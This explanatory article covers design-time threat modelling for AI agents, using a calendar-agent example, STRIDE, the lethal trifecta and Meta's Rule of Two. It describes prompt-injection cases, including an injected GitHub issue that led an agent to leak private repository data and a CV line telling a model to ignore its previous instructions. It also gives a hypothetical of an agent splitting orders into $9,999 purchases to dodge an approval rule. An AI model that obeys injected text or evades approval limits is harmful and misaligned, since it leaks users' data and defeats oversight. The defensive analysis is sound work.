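# Design-time risk analysis for AI agents: finding security and safety flaws before code is written

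## What is design-time risk analysis of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, which are functions for jobs such as reading a calendar, sending an email or running a command. The model picks a tool, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model picks again until it finishes the task. Design-time risk analysis examines such a system before anyone writes its code. Analysts study the tools, permissions and data flows that a team plans to build and look for ways they could leak private data, destroy records or give an outsider control. At this stage, the team can remove a tool from the agent by deleting a line in the design document.

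Engineers call moving a check earlier in a project "shifting left", because project timelines usually run from left to right, with design near the start and testing near the end.

### From testing to security

The phrase began in software testing. Smith (2001), in *Shift-Left Testing*, used it to name a way of working at the computer maker Digital/Compaq. Developers there normally produced a build and handed it to separate testers, who sent back bug reports. When security engineers began replacing the login system in the company's Tru64 UNIX operating system, Smith joined them on the first day and wrote the test specification while they were still writing the functional one. A successful login does not prove that the new code ran properly, so Smith added one line to the specification asking for certain messages in the system log. The developers added the messages, which made the test program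 much simpler. Smith thought the same request would probably have been impractical once much of the code had been written.

Smith justified starting early by saying that "Bugs are cheap when caught young." Judging from the log messages, another reason is that a tester who joins during the specification stage can still change what the developers build.

Security teams adopted the idea. IBM's explainer on shift-left security lists threat modelling first among the core practices and places it in the design phase. Systems engineers have their own "left-shift", and *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) argues that it must now cover the ways AI can fail, because teams that do not understand those failures find the risks late. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), basic architectural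 decisions become fixed at the design stage, and the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially once a system that pursues goals and uses tools is in operation.

Before coding starts, the team has to write down what it might otherwise settle by habit: which tools the agent gets and whose account each one uses, what text reaches the model and who can write it, which actions wait for a person's approval, and what the system will record.

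### The parts of an agent on paper

A designer can list most of an agent's parts. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), sets out a reference design. The model is at the centre, along with the system prompt, the standing instructions in which the developer states the job. The tools sit around the model. Some designs add a planner, which splits a goal into steps, and a retriever, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches. Memory holds the conversation so far, intermediate results and sometimes notes that last from one session to the next. An agent may also exchange messages with other agents, whose output becomes its input.

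Many teams use some tools written by other people. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools, makes these easy to add. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, point out that the added tools can interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and that MCP carries only minimal, optional notes about what a tool does. A designer who plans to use other people's tools therefore has to find out separately which of them can write, delete or send.

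Permissions determine what each tool may access, and they are harder to set for an agent than for a phone app. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, several American universities and other organisations, compares agents with Android apps. An app's developer knows its fixed set of tasks and can request matching permissions at installation. An agent receives its task later, in the user's own words, and the task may change along the way. This is one reason design-time analysis suits narrow agents best. Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with a single job, because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for an agent with a very wide scope.

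The last part is the human gate, a step where a person must approve before the agent continues. The design document should include gates as well as tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use `ping` to send secret keys off a developer's machine. Someone reading the list of exempt commands could, at least in principle, have noticed this flaw without running the program.

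### Drawing the calendar agent

Security engineers organise what they know about a design in a threat model, an account of what a team is building, what can go wrong and what the team will do about it. They usually structure it around four questions, which Yun (2026) describes from a software developer's side in *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI*. The first is "What are we working on?", and students on the courses Yun helps to run answer it with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data that moves between them. These diagrams date from the 1970s, and in the early 2000s security engineers added the trust boundary, a line that marks where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

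Doshi and colleagues supply an example small enough to draw in full. Their calendar agent resolves scheduling conflicts: after each edit to the calendar it looks for clashes, moves meetings and notifies the people affected. It has three tools. `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes the details of one event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. Suppose also that the calendar accepts invitations from outside the company, as many do. The data flows are then these:

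| From | To | What moves | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Calendar | New and changed events | The user |
| Outside senders | Calendar | Invitations, with a title and description | Anyone able to send an invitation |
| Developer | Model | Standing instructions | The developer |
| Calendar | Model, through `list_events` | Every event, with its details | The user and outsiders, mixed together |
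| Model | User, and back | Proposed changes and the user's replies | The model and the user |
| Model | Calendar, through `update_event` | New times or other details | The model |
| Model | Attendees, through `send_email` | Free text | The model |

The drawing shows that `list_events` returns the user's private entries and strangers' invitations in one batch, which the tool list alone would not have revealed. It also shows that the calendar works as a kind of memory, since the model reads back whatever it wrote into an event the next time it reads the calendar.

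Dehghantanha places trust boundaries at two points, and the calendar agent has both. The first is where outside content enters the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. `list_events` crosses this boundary, and designers must treat the content it brings in as hostile. The second is between the model's output and whatever carries it out. `update_event` and `send_email` cross this boundary, and something has to check the output there before it takes effect.

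Researchers differ on whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and system prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model and relies only on the machinery around it, such as the operating system, the written policy and the monitor that permits or refuses each action. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Dehghantanha also tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Still, excluding the model seems more useful for a design review, because the team must then say what would stop a harmful email after the model has already produced the call to `send_email`.

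### What can go wrong

To answer the second question, "What can go wrong?", the team examines the arrows one at a time, often with a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six kinds. Some problems involve no attacker. In an example conversation from Doshi and colleagues, the user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent proposes moving the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The notification email to colleagues then reveals the appointment. The user had approved the new meeting time but was not asked about the wording of the email, which caused the harm.

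Other answers involve outsiders, and most of these begin with prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model obeys as if it were an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. An attacker could also hide instructions in the description field of a calendar invitation, where the model has the user's whole calendar in its context and can use an email tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label. They cite earlier work in which an email invitation let attackers locate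 a person, take data and turn on a boiler.

SQL injection is a similar fault in database software, and engineers found a cure for it. An attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the program pastes them into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the query's structure before filling in the user's text, so the database cannot read that text as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, or word fragments, and according to David C, it only predicts the next token.

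Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the difficulty into a formula. Take one of the vectors by which a model represents text internally, and try to tell whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser errs with probability

P = ½ × (1 − TV)

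where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the vectors from trusted text differ as a group from the vectors from untrusted text. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, the guesser is still wrong once in a hundred times, and the error disappears only at exactly 1. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "you" and "should" have the same vector in an instruction as in an email. Deeper in the model the vectors also reflect context, and for these Pant and colleagues assume an overlap instead of deriving it, with successful published attacks as their support. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention from inside such a model, without telling a designer how often any particular model will fail. It also does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead,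 and a team can choose that arrangement at the design stage.

Training has made prompt injection harder in practice. Willison (2026), the programmer who named the attack in 2022, discussed an email-reading assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts, and credited much of the improvement to AI companies' training. He still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes, but it also describes the newer model as more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI thinks the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

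David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. On this view, a designer can easily work out the worst case from the plans by imagining that the attacker controls the agent's tools directly. An attacker with the calendar agent's three tools could read every event, alter any of them and write to anyone in the user's name.

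### What to do about it, and whether it was enough

The third question is "What are we going to do about it?", and Yun mentions addressing a risk, accepting it, transferring it to someone else and ignoring it. For the calendar agent, a team could limit emails to a fixed template with the new time and place, or show the user the full text of each email before it goes out. The template rules out the flexible negotiation that was the reason for using a language model, and the approvals take up the user's attention. Some risk remains whatever the team chooses. David C's advice is that a language model may be the wrong tool for a job where that leftover risk would be unacceptable. A team that has not started coding can still take that advice with little wasted work.

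The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", prompts the team to review its answers to the other three. The team checks whether the diagram includes everyone who can write event text, and whether it has made a decision about each arrow that crosses a trust boundary. The answers hold only for the current design. The calendar agent can currently send email but not read it. Doshi and colleagues imagine it negotiating with attendees, which would require a tool for reading their replies, and that tool would give outsiders' text a second route into the agent.

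### Code scanning, red-teaming and monitoring

This analysis can be done before any code is written. A code scanner, by contrast, searches an existing program for faults such as an unchecked input. It could pass all three calendar functions as correct, because the medical appointment can leak even when every function works as intended. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) likewise covers the risks that come from an agent's architecture and access to tools, and excludes software vulnerabilities.

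Red-teaming means attacking a working agent to see whether the attacks succeed. It produces evidence about how a particular model behaves, which a diagram can't provide. But that evidence covers only the attacks people tried, and Willison worries that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed after the 6,000 failed attempts.

Monitoring takes place while the agent is in use. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries and their failed calls may reveal them. Monitoring depends on earlier design work. The designers have to know what normal operation looks like, and someone has to ask for the records, as Smith asked for log messages in the login system.

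Design-time analysis of agents also differs from using AI to secure ordinary software, though the two share a vocabulary. In June, AWS (2026) announced that its Security Agent can read an application's design documents or source code and generate a threat model with recommended mitigations. An AI agent does the analysis, and the application need not contain any AI. If a team gave such a tool the plans for a calendar agent, the team would be using an AI assistant to do design-time analysis of an agent.

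## How can safe parts combine into an unsafe agent?

The calendar agent leaked a medical appointment even though every tool worked as intended. This is an emergent risk, one that comes from the interaction of parts and that nobody would find by examining each part alone. Software engineers know a version of this problem as feature interaction, where two features that are safe separately conflict when they run together. Doshi and colleagues argue that machine learning makes such conflicts harder to predict because its components lack explicit specifications.

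Agents can have two kinds of emergent risk. Composition risks come from the parts an agent has and how data can pass between them, for example when one tool reads secrets and another publishes text. A reviewer can find these risks in a diagram. Interaction risks develop over time as agents respond to each other's actions. A diagram may show that the conditions for these risks exist, but it can't show how the agents will behave after many exchanges.

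### The GitHub leak

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories, which may be public or private. Anyone can file an issue to report a problem with a public repository, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the repository. GitHub also provides an MCP server, a program that gives agents tools for working with repositories.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security company staged on demonstration repositories. Its researchers filed an issue containing a prompt injection in a public repository. Then, acting as the repository's owner, they asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue and followed its instructions. It fetched information from the owner's private repositories, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America, and published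 it in a pull request on the public repository.

Every tool worked as GitHub intended, and an owner might reasonably want an agent that can read issues, read private code and open pull requests. Invariant Labs therefore treated the leak as an architectural problem rather than a flaw in the server's code. Claude Desktop, the program the researchers used, also has a safeguard: it asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. But many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching.

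Invariant Labs suggested limiting the agent to one repository per session, which would have kept the private repositories out of reach while it was reading public issues. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced two other options. One lets users choose individual tools, so they can enable the tools for reading files and issues but not the one that opens pull requests. The other, Lockdown mode, hides content in public repositories unless it comes from people with push access, who can already change the code. These measures also limit what the agent can do. In Lockdown mode, for example, it can't help with bug reports from strangers, which are a large part of why projects have public issues.

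Invariant Labs had written that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching its server. Lockdown mode works on the server by withholding content, but it has no effect on hostile text that reaches the agent through another company's tool.

### Two rules for spotting dangerous combinations

Three weeks after the GitHub demonstration, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described the danger in general terms. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. An attacker can then easily trick it into sending the data out. GitHub's server alone supplied all three capabilities. Users can also assemble the three from separate tools, and Willison warns that the vendors cannot protect users who do this.

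A designer can break the trifecta by removing any one of its three parts. Willison (2026) writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that external communication is the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests ChatGPT can make.

It isn't always obvious which tools communicate externally. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send emails to its own user without asking for approval. These emails could contain images stored on outside websites, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker. A designer who diagrammed only the data flow from the agent to the user would have missed the flow from the user's device to the outside website.

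Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. Meta borrowed the name from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. Under that guideline, programmers should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

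Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. The designer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. Running it in a test environment without real mail removes B. The designer could deal with C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked combining A and C as "safe", although an agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) could do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

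Suppose an agent reads strangers' issues on a public repository and can merge code into it, but has no access to anything private. It therefore doesn't have the trifecta, but an attacker could still write an issue that persuades it to merge harmful code, which other people would then download. Whether this agent passes the Rule of Two depends on whether the team counts a public repository as a sensitive system. On Ayzenberg's reading they should, but a reviewer thinking mainly of private data could easily decide otherwise.

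Suppose the calendar agent's designers block outside invitations, so that only the user can write events. The agent now has B and C without A, so it passes both rules. It can still email the details of a medical appointment to the user's colleagues, because that leak doesn't require an attacker. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not address agent mistakes or excessive privileges. A design that passes is better protected against outsiders, but the team still has to ask what the agent could do wrong without an attacker.

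Designs that keep all three properties often rely on human approval, but the evidence that approval works is poor. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

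Meta intends its rule to apply only until models can reliably refuse prompt injections, and some recent results suggest they are getting closer. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. Willison also doubts that auto mode could stop a software package that has routine-looking installation instructions but steals data when it runs.

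### Seven design dimensions

The two rules describe an agent by three properties. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, use seven. Their survey of 128 papers places agents on a scale of flexibility for each design dimension and connects the dimensions to different sorts of risk:

| Dimension | Least flexible | Most flexible | What flexibility mainly increases |
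|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No external data | Any external data | Ways in for an attacker |
| Memory | None | Lasts across sessions | Ways in for an attacker |
| Tools | None | Any tool | Ways in for an attacker |
| Workflow | Simple chatbot | Model decides the steps | Model errors, such as obeying the wrong instructions |
| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Any sensitive data | Severity of the consequences |
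| Action | Text replies | Changes to the environment | Severity of the consequences |
| User interface | Text only | Interactive web elements | Severity of the consequences |

The last column also gives the usual order of events in an attack. Hostile text enters the system, the model makes an error, and the error has consequences. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, in which a malicious document arrived in a company email. The agent's retrieval system passed the document's contents to the model, and sensitive data went to the attacker's server without the user doing anything.

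The dimensions of input trust, access sensitivity and action correspond roughly to the trifecta. The others help a reviewer notice what the trifecta leaves out or hides. The Copilot Cowork flaw, for example, depended on how the user interface displayed images.

The calendar agent scores fairly low on tools because its designers chose all three. It scores high on workflow and action because the model decides what to do and can change events and send email. If it accepts outside invitations, it also scores high on input trust. Memory is easy to misjudge because the calendar serves as memory, but the design document may not list it as such. Kim and colleagues treat the dimensions as separate in principle, but note that how a team builds an agent can make them depend on each other.

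The scales are useful for comparing two versions of a design, but they don't give probabilities. The team also can't tell from high scores for access and action which tool will pass what data to which other tool.

### Searching the combinations

To find that out, somebody has to look at the tools in combination, and there are soon too many combinations to inspect by eye. The order matters: an agent that reads a secret and then publishes a page can leak the secret, while one that publishes first and reads afterwards has leaked nothing yet. With n tools, the number of ordered pairs is

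n × (n − 1)

The calendar agent's three tools form 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs, which a reviewer can check quickly. An agent with 20 tools has 20 × 19 = 380 pairs. Checking them at a minute each would take more than six hours, and adding one more tool would create another 40 pairs. Checking pairs also isn't enough, because an unsafe sequence can involve more than two tools. The GitHub leak involved reading an issue, reading private data and opening a pull request, and 20 tools can form 6,840 sequences of three different tools.

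*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by drawing a graph. For each tool, it lists the preconditions (what the tool needs before it can run), the effects and the harms those effects could enable. A file-sharing tool, for example, needs an existing document, a recipient and an account with permission to change the sharing settings. Its effect is to give the recipient access, and the possible harm is giving access to someone who should not have it.

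They then draw an arrow from one tool to another wherever an effect of the first could satisfy a precondition of the second. A tool that creates documents gets an arrow to the file-sharing tool because it can supply the document to share. Reading a document does not satisfy the precondition of having permission to change its sharing settings.

A team could fill in the same information for the calendar agent by hand:

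| Tool | Preconditions | Effects | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Permission to read the calendar | The model has event details and attendees | None by itself |
| `update_event` | An event to change and new details | The event changes | A lost or misplaced meeting |
| `send_email` | An address and something to write | Text reaches another person | Disclosure of private details |

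Three of the six ordered pairs of tools get an arrow. `list_events` supplies the event that `update_event` changes and the addresses that `send_email` uses, and `update_event` supplies the change that `send_email` announces. To search the graph, the team starts from a harm and follows the arrows backward. In the medical leak, the disclosure happens at `send_email`, and one step back is `list_events`, which returns private details along with the addresses.

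The graph doesn't show the calendar's role as memory. It has no arrow from `update_event` to `list_events`, because `list_events` can run whether or not `update_event` has run first. The data flow diagram does show that role, so a team would benefit from drawing both.

Jung and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied the method to a simulated collection of 30 services with 914 tools. Those tools form 834,482 ordered pairs, which would take about seven years of full-time work to check at a minute each. They had a language model read the tool descriptions and judge the connections, which left 29,367 arrows, or 3.5% of the pairs. Even this graph is too large to search completely. Each tool has 32 arrows leading into it on average, so very roughly 32⁷, or 34 billion, paths of eight tools could end at a given tool. Jung and colleagues therefore start at a tool that could cause a given harm and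 take random steps backward.

An arrow means only that one tool could make another possible. The second tool may have other preconditions that nothing satisfies, and the same path may be legitimate work, such as sharing a document with a colleague. To see which paths led to harm, Jung and colleagues turned them into scenarios that began with a harmless request from the user, and ran 250 on each of four models. On average, 19.2% ended in a harm that two other models, acting as judges, both confirmed. The rate ranged from 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for GLM-5.2. A reviewer should therefore investigate a path in the graph before treating it as a flaw.

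The main benefit of using the graph seems to be that the scenarios cover a wider range of tools. Jung and colleagues compared their graph-based method, X-AgentRed, with STAC, in which a language model proposes the chains of tools itself. They suspected that models would keep returning to combinations familiar from training. STAC's scenarios used 13.9% of the available tools and led to harm 10.5% of the time, while X-AgentRed's used 41.5% of the tools. The graph may not explain the whole difference, because X-AgentRed's scenarios were also longer and the two methods learned from failed attempts differently.

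A team can draw a tool graph before writing any code because it requires only descriptions of the tools. Those descriptions must be accurate. Jung and colleagues could correct the preconditions and redraw the arrows when a scenario got stuck, but a team with nothing to run cannot do this. If the team also decides in advance which steps the agent may take and in what order, an algorithm can check the resulting workflow graph. A tool graph is for cases where the model chooses the steps.

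### When agents respond to each other

Adding more agents creates risks that may not appear until the agents have been working together for some time. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider agents that all belong to one organisation and are set up under its control. They write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", even in this setting.

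In one hypothetical example, a retailer has two agents. The inventory agent tries to keep products in stock, and the cash-flow agent tries to keep as little money as possible tied up in unsold goods. One product occasionally sells out, so the inventory agent orders enough to hold three months of stock. The cash-flow agent starts delaying purchase orders. The inventory agent then marks all its orders "critical" to force them through, and the cash-flow agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for any order over $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

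Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts and ends up with too much of some products and too little of others. Reid and colleagues call this failure mode mixed motive dynamics. It can happen without any outsider's involvement, even if both agents understand their jobs.

A diagram of the retailer's system would have shown two agents with opposing targets acting on the same purchase orders. If it listed permissions, a reviewer might also have asked why the cash-flow agent could create approval rules, and whether a limit on single orders would be effective when the inventory agent chooses their size. A limit on total spending per supplier per week would be harder to evade. The reviewer would have had much more trouble predicting the $9,999 orders, because they were the fifth move in a sequence where each move was a response to the one before.

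Reid and colleagues describe five other failure modes, also with invented examples, which explain how the failures work but not how common they are. In the failure modes' names, "monoculture" means a group of agents built on the same or similar models, and "theory of mind" means the ability to work out what others know, want and are likely to do.

| Failure mode | Example | What a diagram could show |
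|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and the purchasing, production and shipping agents all act on the figure | Several agents depend on one forecast that nobody checks |
| Communication failure | An agent running a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but fragile, and another agent tells the public that power is back | One agent acts on free text from another |
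| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new scheme | All five use that model |
| Conformity bias | A group of planning agents goes along with one agent's early preference for social-media advertising | No agent has the job of criticising the plan |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% and ends the surge | The ordering and pricing agents have no link between them |

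Monoculture is the easiest of these to find at the design stage. Reid and colleagues trace it to the system's specification, and a reviewer can see it as soon as the diagram names the model behind each agent. A reviewer can also see that ordering and pricing aren't linked, although people reading a diagram tend to look at the arrows and overlook missing ones. For conformity bias, a reviewer can see that nobody checks the group's conclusions, but can't tell from the diagram whether these agents will give in to each other. The communication failure is probably the hardest to find, because the arrow between the two agents looks normal and the problem is one word that they use differently.

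Designers can also anticipate some risks from how the agents are organised. Reid and colleagues consider mixed motives a greater danger when each agent has its own lasting task, as when each department in a company runs its own agent, than when a central agent assigns the work. But if a central agent divides up a task badly, the agents below it usually can't see enough of the whole to notice. In either layout, an agent's behaviour depends on earlier messages and events, and it may act quite differently after several rounds than it did at the start. Reid and colleagues therefore rely mainly on simulation to study these risks before deployment.

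## How do STRIDE and MAESTRO find threats in an agent's design?

After drawing the calendar agent's data flow diagram, a reviewer still has to decide what to look for at each point. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE, the best-known checklist for this, at Microsoft in the 1990s. It is named after the initials of its six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have. MAESTRO, a newer method for AI agents, divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each.

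### STRIDE on the calendar agent

The threats reviewers check for depend on the part of the diagram. They normally check people and outside systems for spoofing and repudiation. They check data stores and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They check processes, the parts that do something with data, for all six kinds of threat in STRIDE.

The calendar agent has one process (the agent itself), one data store (the calendar) and four outside parties: the user, the attendees, the developer and anyone else who can send an invitation. It has eight data flows, counting the conversation with the user as two. The number of checks is therefore

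(4 × 2) + (1 × 6) + (1 × 3) + (8 × 3) = 41

Most of them reveal nothing interesting. The table gives one threat from each category and a design change that would prevent or limit it.

| Category | Property violated | Where | Threat | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Authenticity | Outside senders | A stranger sends an invitation in the name of the user's manager, and the agent moves other meetings to make room | Ordinary code checks the sender's verified address against the company directory |
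| Tampering (improperly changing data) | Integrity | Calendar | The agent overwrites the notes in an event while moving it | `update_event` can change only start and end times |
| Repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove) | Non-repudiation | Agent | The agent uses the user's account, so nobody can tell which of them moved a meeting | The agent gets its own account, and a log records each tool call |
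| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Flow from calendar to model | `list_events` returns private details that the model doesn't need, and they end up in an email | `list_events` returns only the times of private events |
| Denial of service | Availability | Agent | Two meetings that can't both fit keep the agent rescheduling and emailing people indefinitely | The agent may make at most three rounds of changes after each edit by a person |
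| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have) | Authorisation | Agent | Someone who may only send invitations writes text that makes the agent email them the user's calendar | Emails follow a fixed template with the new time and place |

The endless rescheduling can happen without an attacker. A reviewer can find it by noticing that the agent runs after each calendar edit and that moving a meeting is itself an edit.

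Fixes can also create new threats. The log that helps prevent repudiation is a new data store that may contain private appointments, so the team has to add it to the diagram and check it too.

### Attacks that break no access rule

The last row of the table, elevation of privilege, doesn't fit agents well. In ordinary software, it usually means that someone gets past a rule, as when a normal user finds a way to delete other people's files, and a better access check fixes the problem. But when a hostile invitation takes over the calendar agent, the agent reads the calendar and sends an email, and every access check passes because it is allowed to do both.

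OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a list of threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, has a separate entry for tool misuse, which it defines as manipulating an agent into abusing its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". In one of its examples, hidden instructions make an office assistant search the user's data for sensitive information and then send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. The calendar agent might be vulnerable to the same attack through `update_event`, even though the tool's name doesn't suggest that it sends data. If the tool can change an event's attendees, it can add an outsider, and many calendar services then send the new attendee the event's details.

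A reviewer could also file the attack under spoofing, because the text poses as an instruction from the user, or under information disclosure, because the attack exposes data. The label matters mainly because it suggests a fix. Spoofing suggests verifying senders, but a verified sender can still write hostile text. It seems more useful to ask what each person who can write to the agent could make it do with the permissions it already has. David C recommends imagining a similar worst case, in which the attacker controls the tools directly.

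Threat-modelling methods can miss important risks. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three methods to a system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. They compared the results with the nine relevant risks from OWASP's top ten for applications built on language models. The method based on STRIDE found three of the nine but missed prompt injection, even though the system reads emails from outsiders. The other two, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, found the same three plus prompt injection. None of the three methods found excessive agency, which means giving a model more power or independence than its job requires.

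The result comes from only one system, and the STRIDE-based method uses ready-made threat lists that happen to omit prompt injection. The result therefore reflects those lists more than STRIDE's six categories. Still, a team that relies on a ready-made list is likely to miss any threat the list omits.

### How STRIDE-AI changes the categories

One response is to give the six categories new meanings. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, do this for AI systems in general. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name for a different method in 2021.)

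| STRIDE | STRIDE-AI | Example from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service offers free access to GPT-4 and records its users' private code |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants hidden triggers in the training data |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Someone turns off the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
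| Information disclosure | Model inversion | An attacker reconstructs patients' data by querying a medical model repeatedly |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially designed inputs use as much time and energy as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt persuades a model to ignore its safety training |

These meanings suit a team that trains its own model. The calendar agent's designers would probably use another company's model and could do little about its training data. Model inversion is also too narrow for them, because it concerns information a model learned in training, while the medical appointment came from the calendar when the agent was running. A reviewer who replaced "information disclosure" with "model inversion" would have no category for that leak, so it seems safer to add the new meanings to the old ones.

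*LLM in the Middle* (2025) also reinterprets STRIDE's six categories for language models. *ASTRIDE* (2025), an automated system, adds a seventh category for attacks specific to agents.

To use STRIDE-AI, a team first draws the data flows and marks the "probabilistic trust boundaries". It then checks each boundary against the six categories, builds attack trees and uses a risk score to choose mitigations. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't define a probabilistic trust boundary, but the calendar agent suggests what they mean. Ordinary code that checks whether an email follows a template gives the same answer every time, while a model that has to recognise hostile instructions in an invitation may succeed nine times and fail the tenth. If the diagram marks the places where safety depends on the model's judgement, reviewers can see how many of their defences rely on it.

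### A small attack tree

An attack tree starts with something an attacker wants and works backward to the conditions that would make it possible. Some branches are alternatives, while others contain several conditions that must all hold. Suppose an outsider wants to read the private appointments in the calendar agent's original design, before any of the changes in the STRIDE table:

- The agent discloses the appointments. All of these must hold:
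  - An invitation containing hidden instructions reaches the calendar.
  - The model obeys the instructions.
  - At least one route out is open:
    - Email: `list_events` returns private details, and `send_email` can send free text to the outsider.
    - Invitation: `update_event` can add the outsider to a private event.
- Or the outsider steals the user's calendar password.

The team can use the tree to test the changes it is considering. Hiding the details of private events from the model blocks the email route but not the invitation route, because the agent can still add someone to an event without seeing its details, and the calendar service then sends that person the details. Limiting `update_event` to start and end times blocks the invitation route, although the STRIDE table lists that change for a different reason.

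Allowing emails only to people who are attending one of the user's events probably wouldn't close the email route. The attacker has just sent the user an invitation, and so is probably listed as attending that event.

Only one condition in the agent's branch depends on how the model behaves, and the team can settle the others in the design. If the team keeps outside invitations from reaching the agent, or closes both routes out, an attack through this branch fails however often the model obeys hostile text. Stealing the password would still work, since it doesn't involve the agent.

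### Scoring the risk

STRIDE-AI scores each threat with a common formula:

R = L × I

L is the likelihood and I is the impact, each scored from 1 to 5. An attack that needs large resources and has no public tools gets a likelihood of 1, and one that a beginner could carry out with automated tools gets a 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and anything below 6 is low. A team can use this scale at the design stage because it doesn't require test results.

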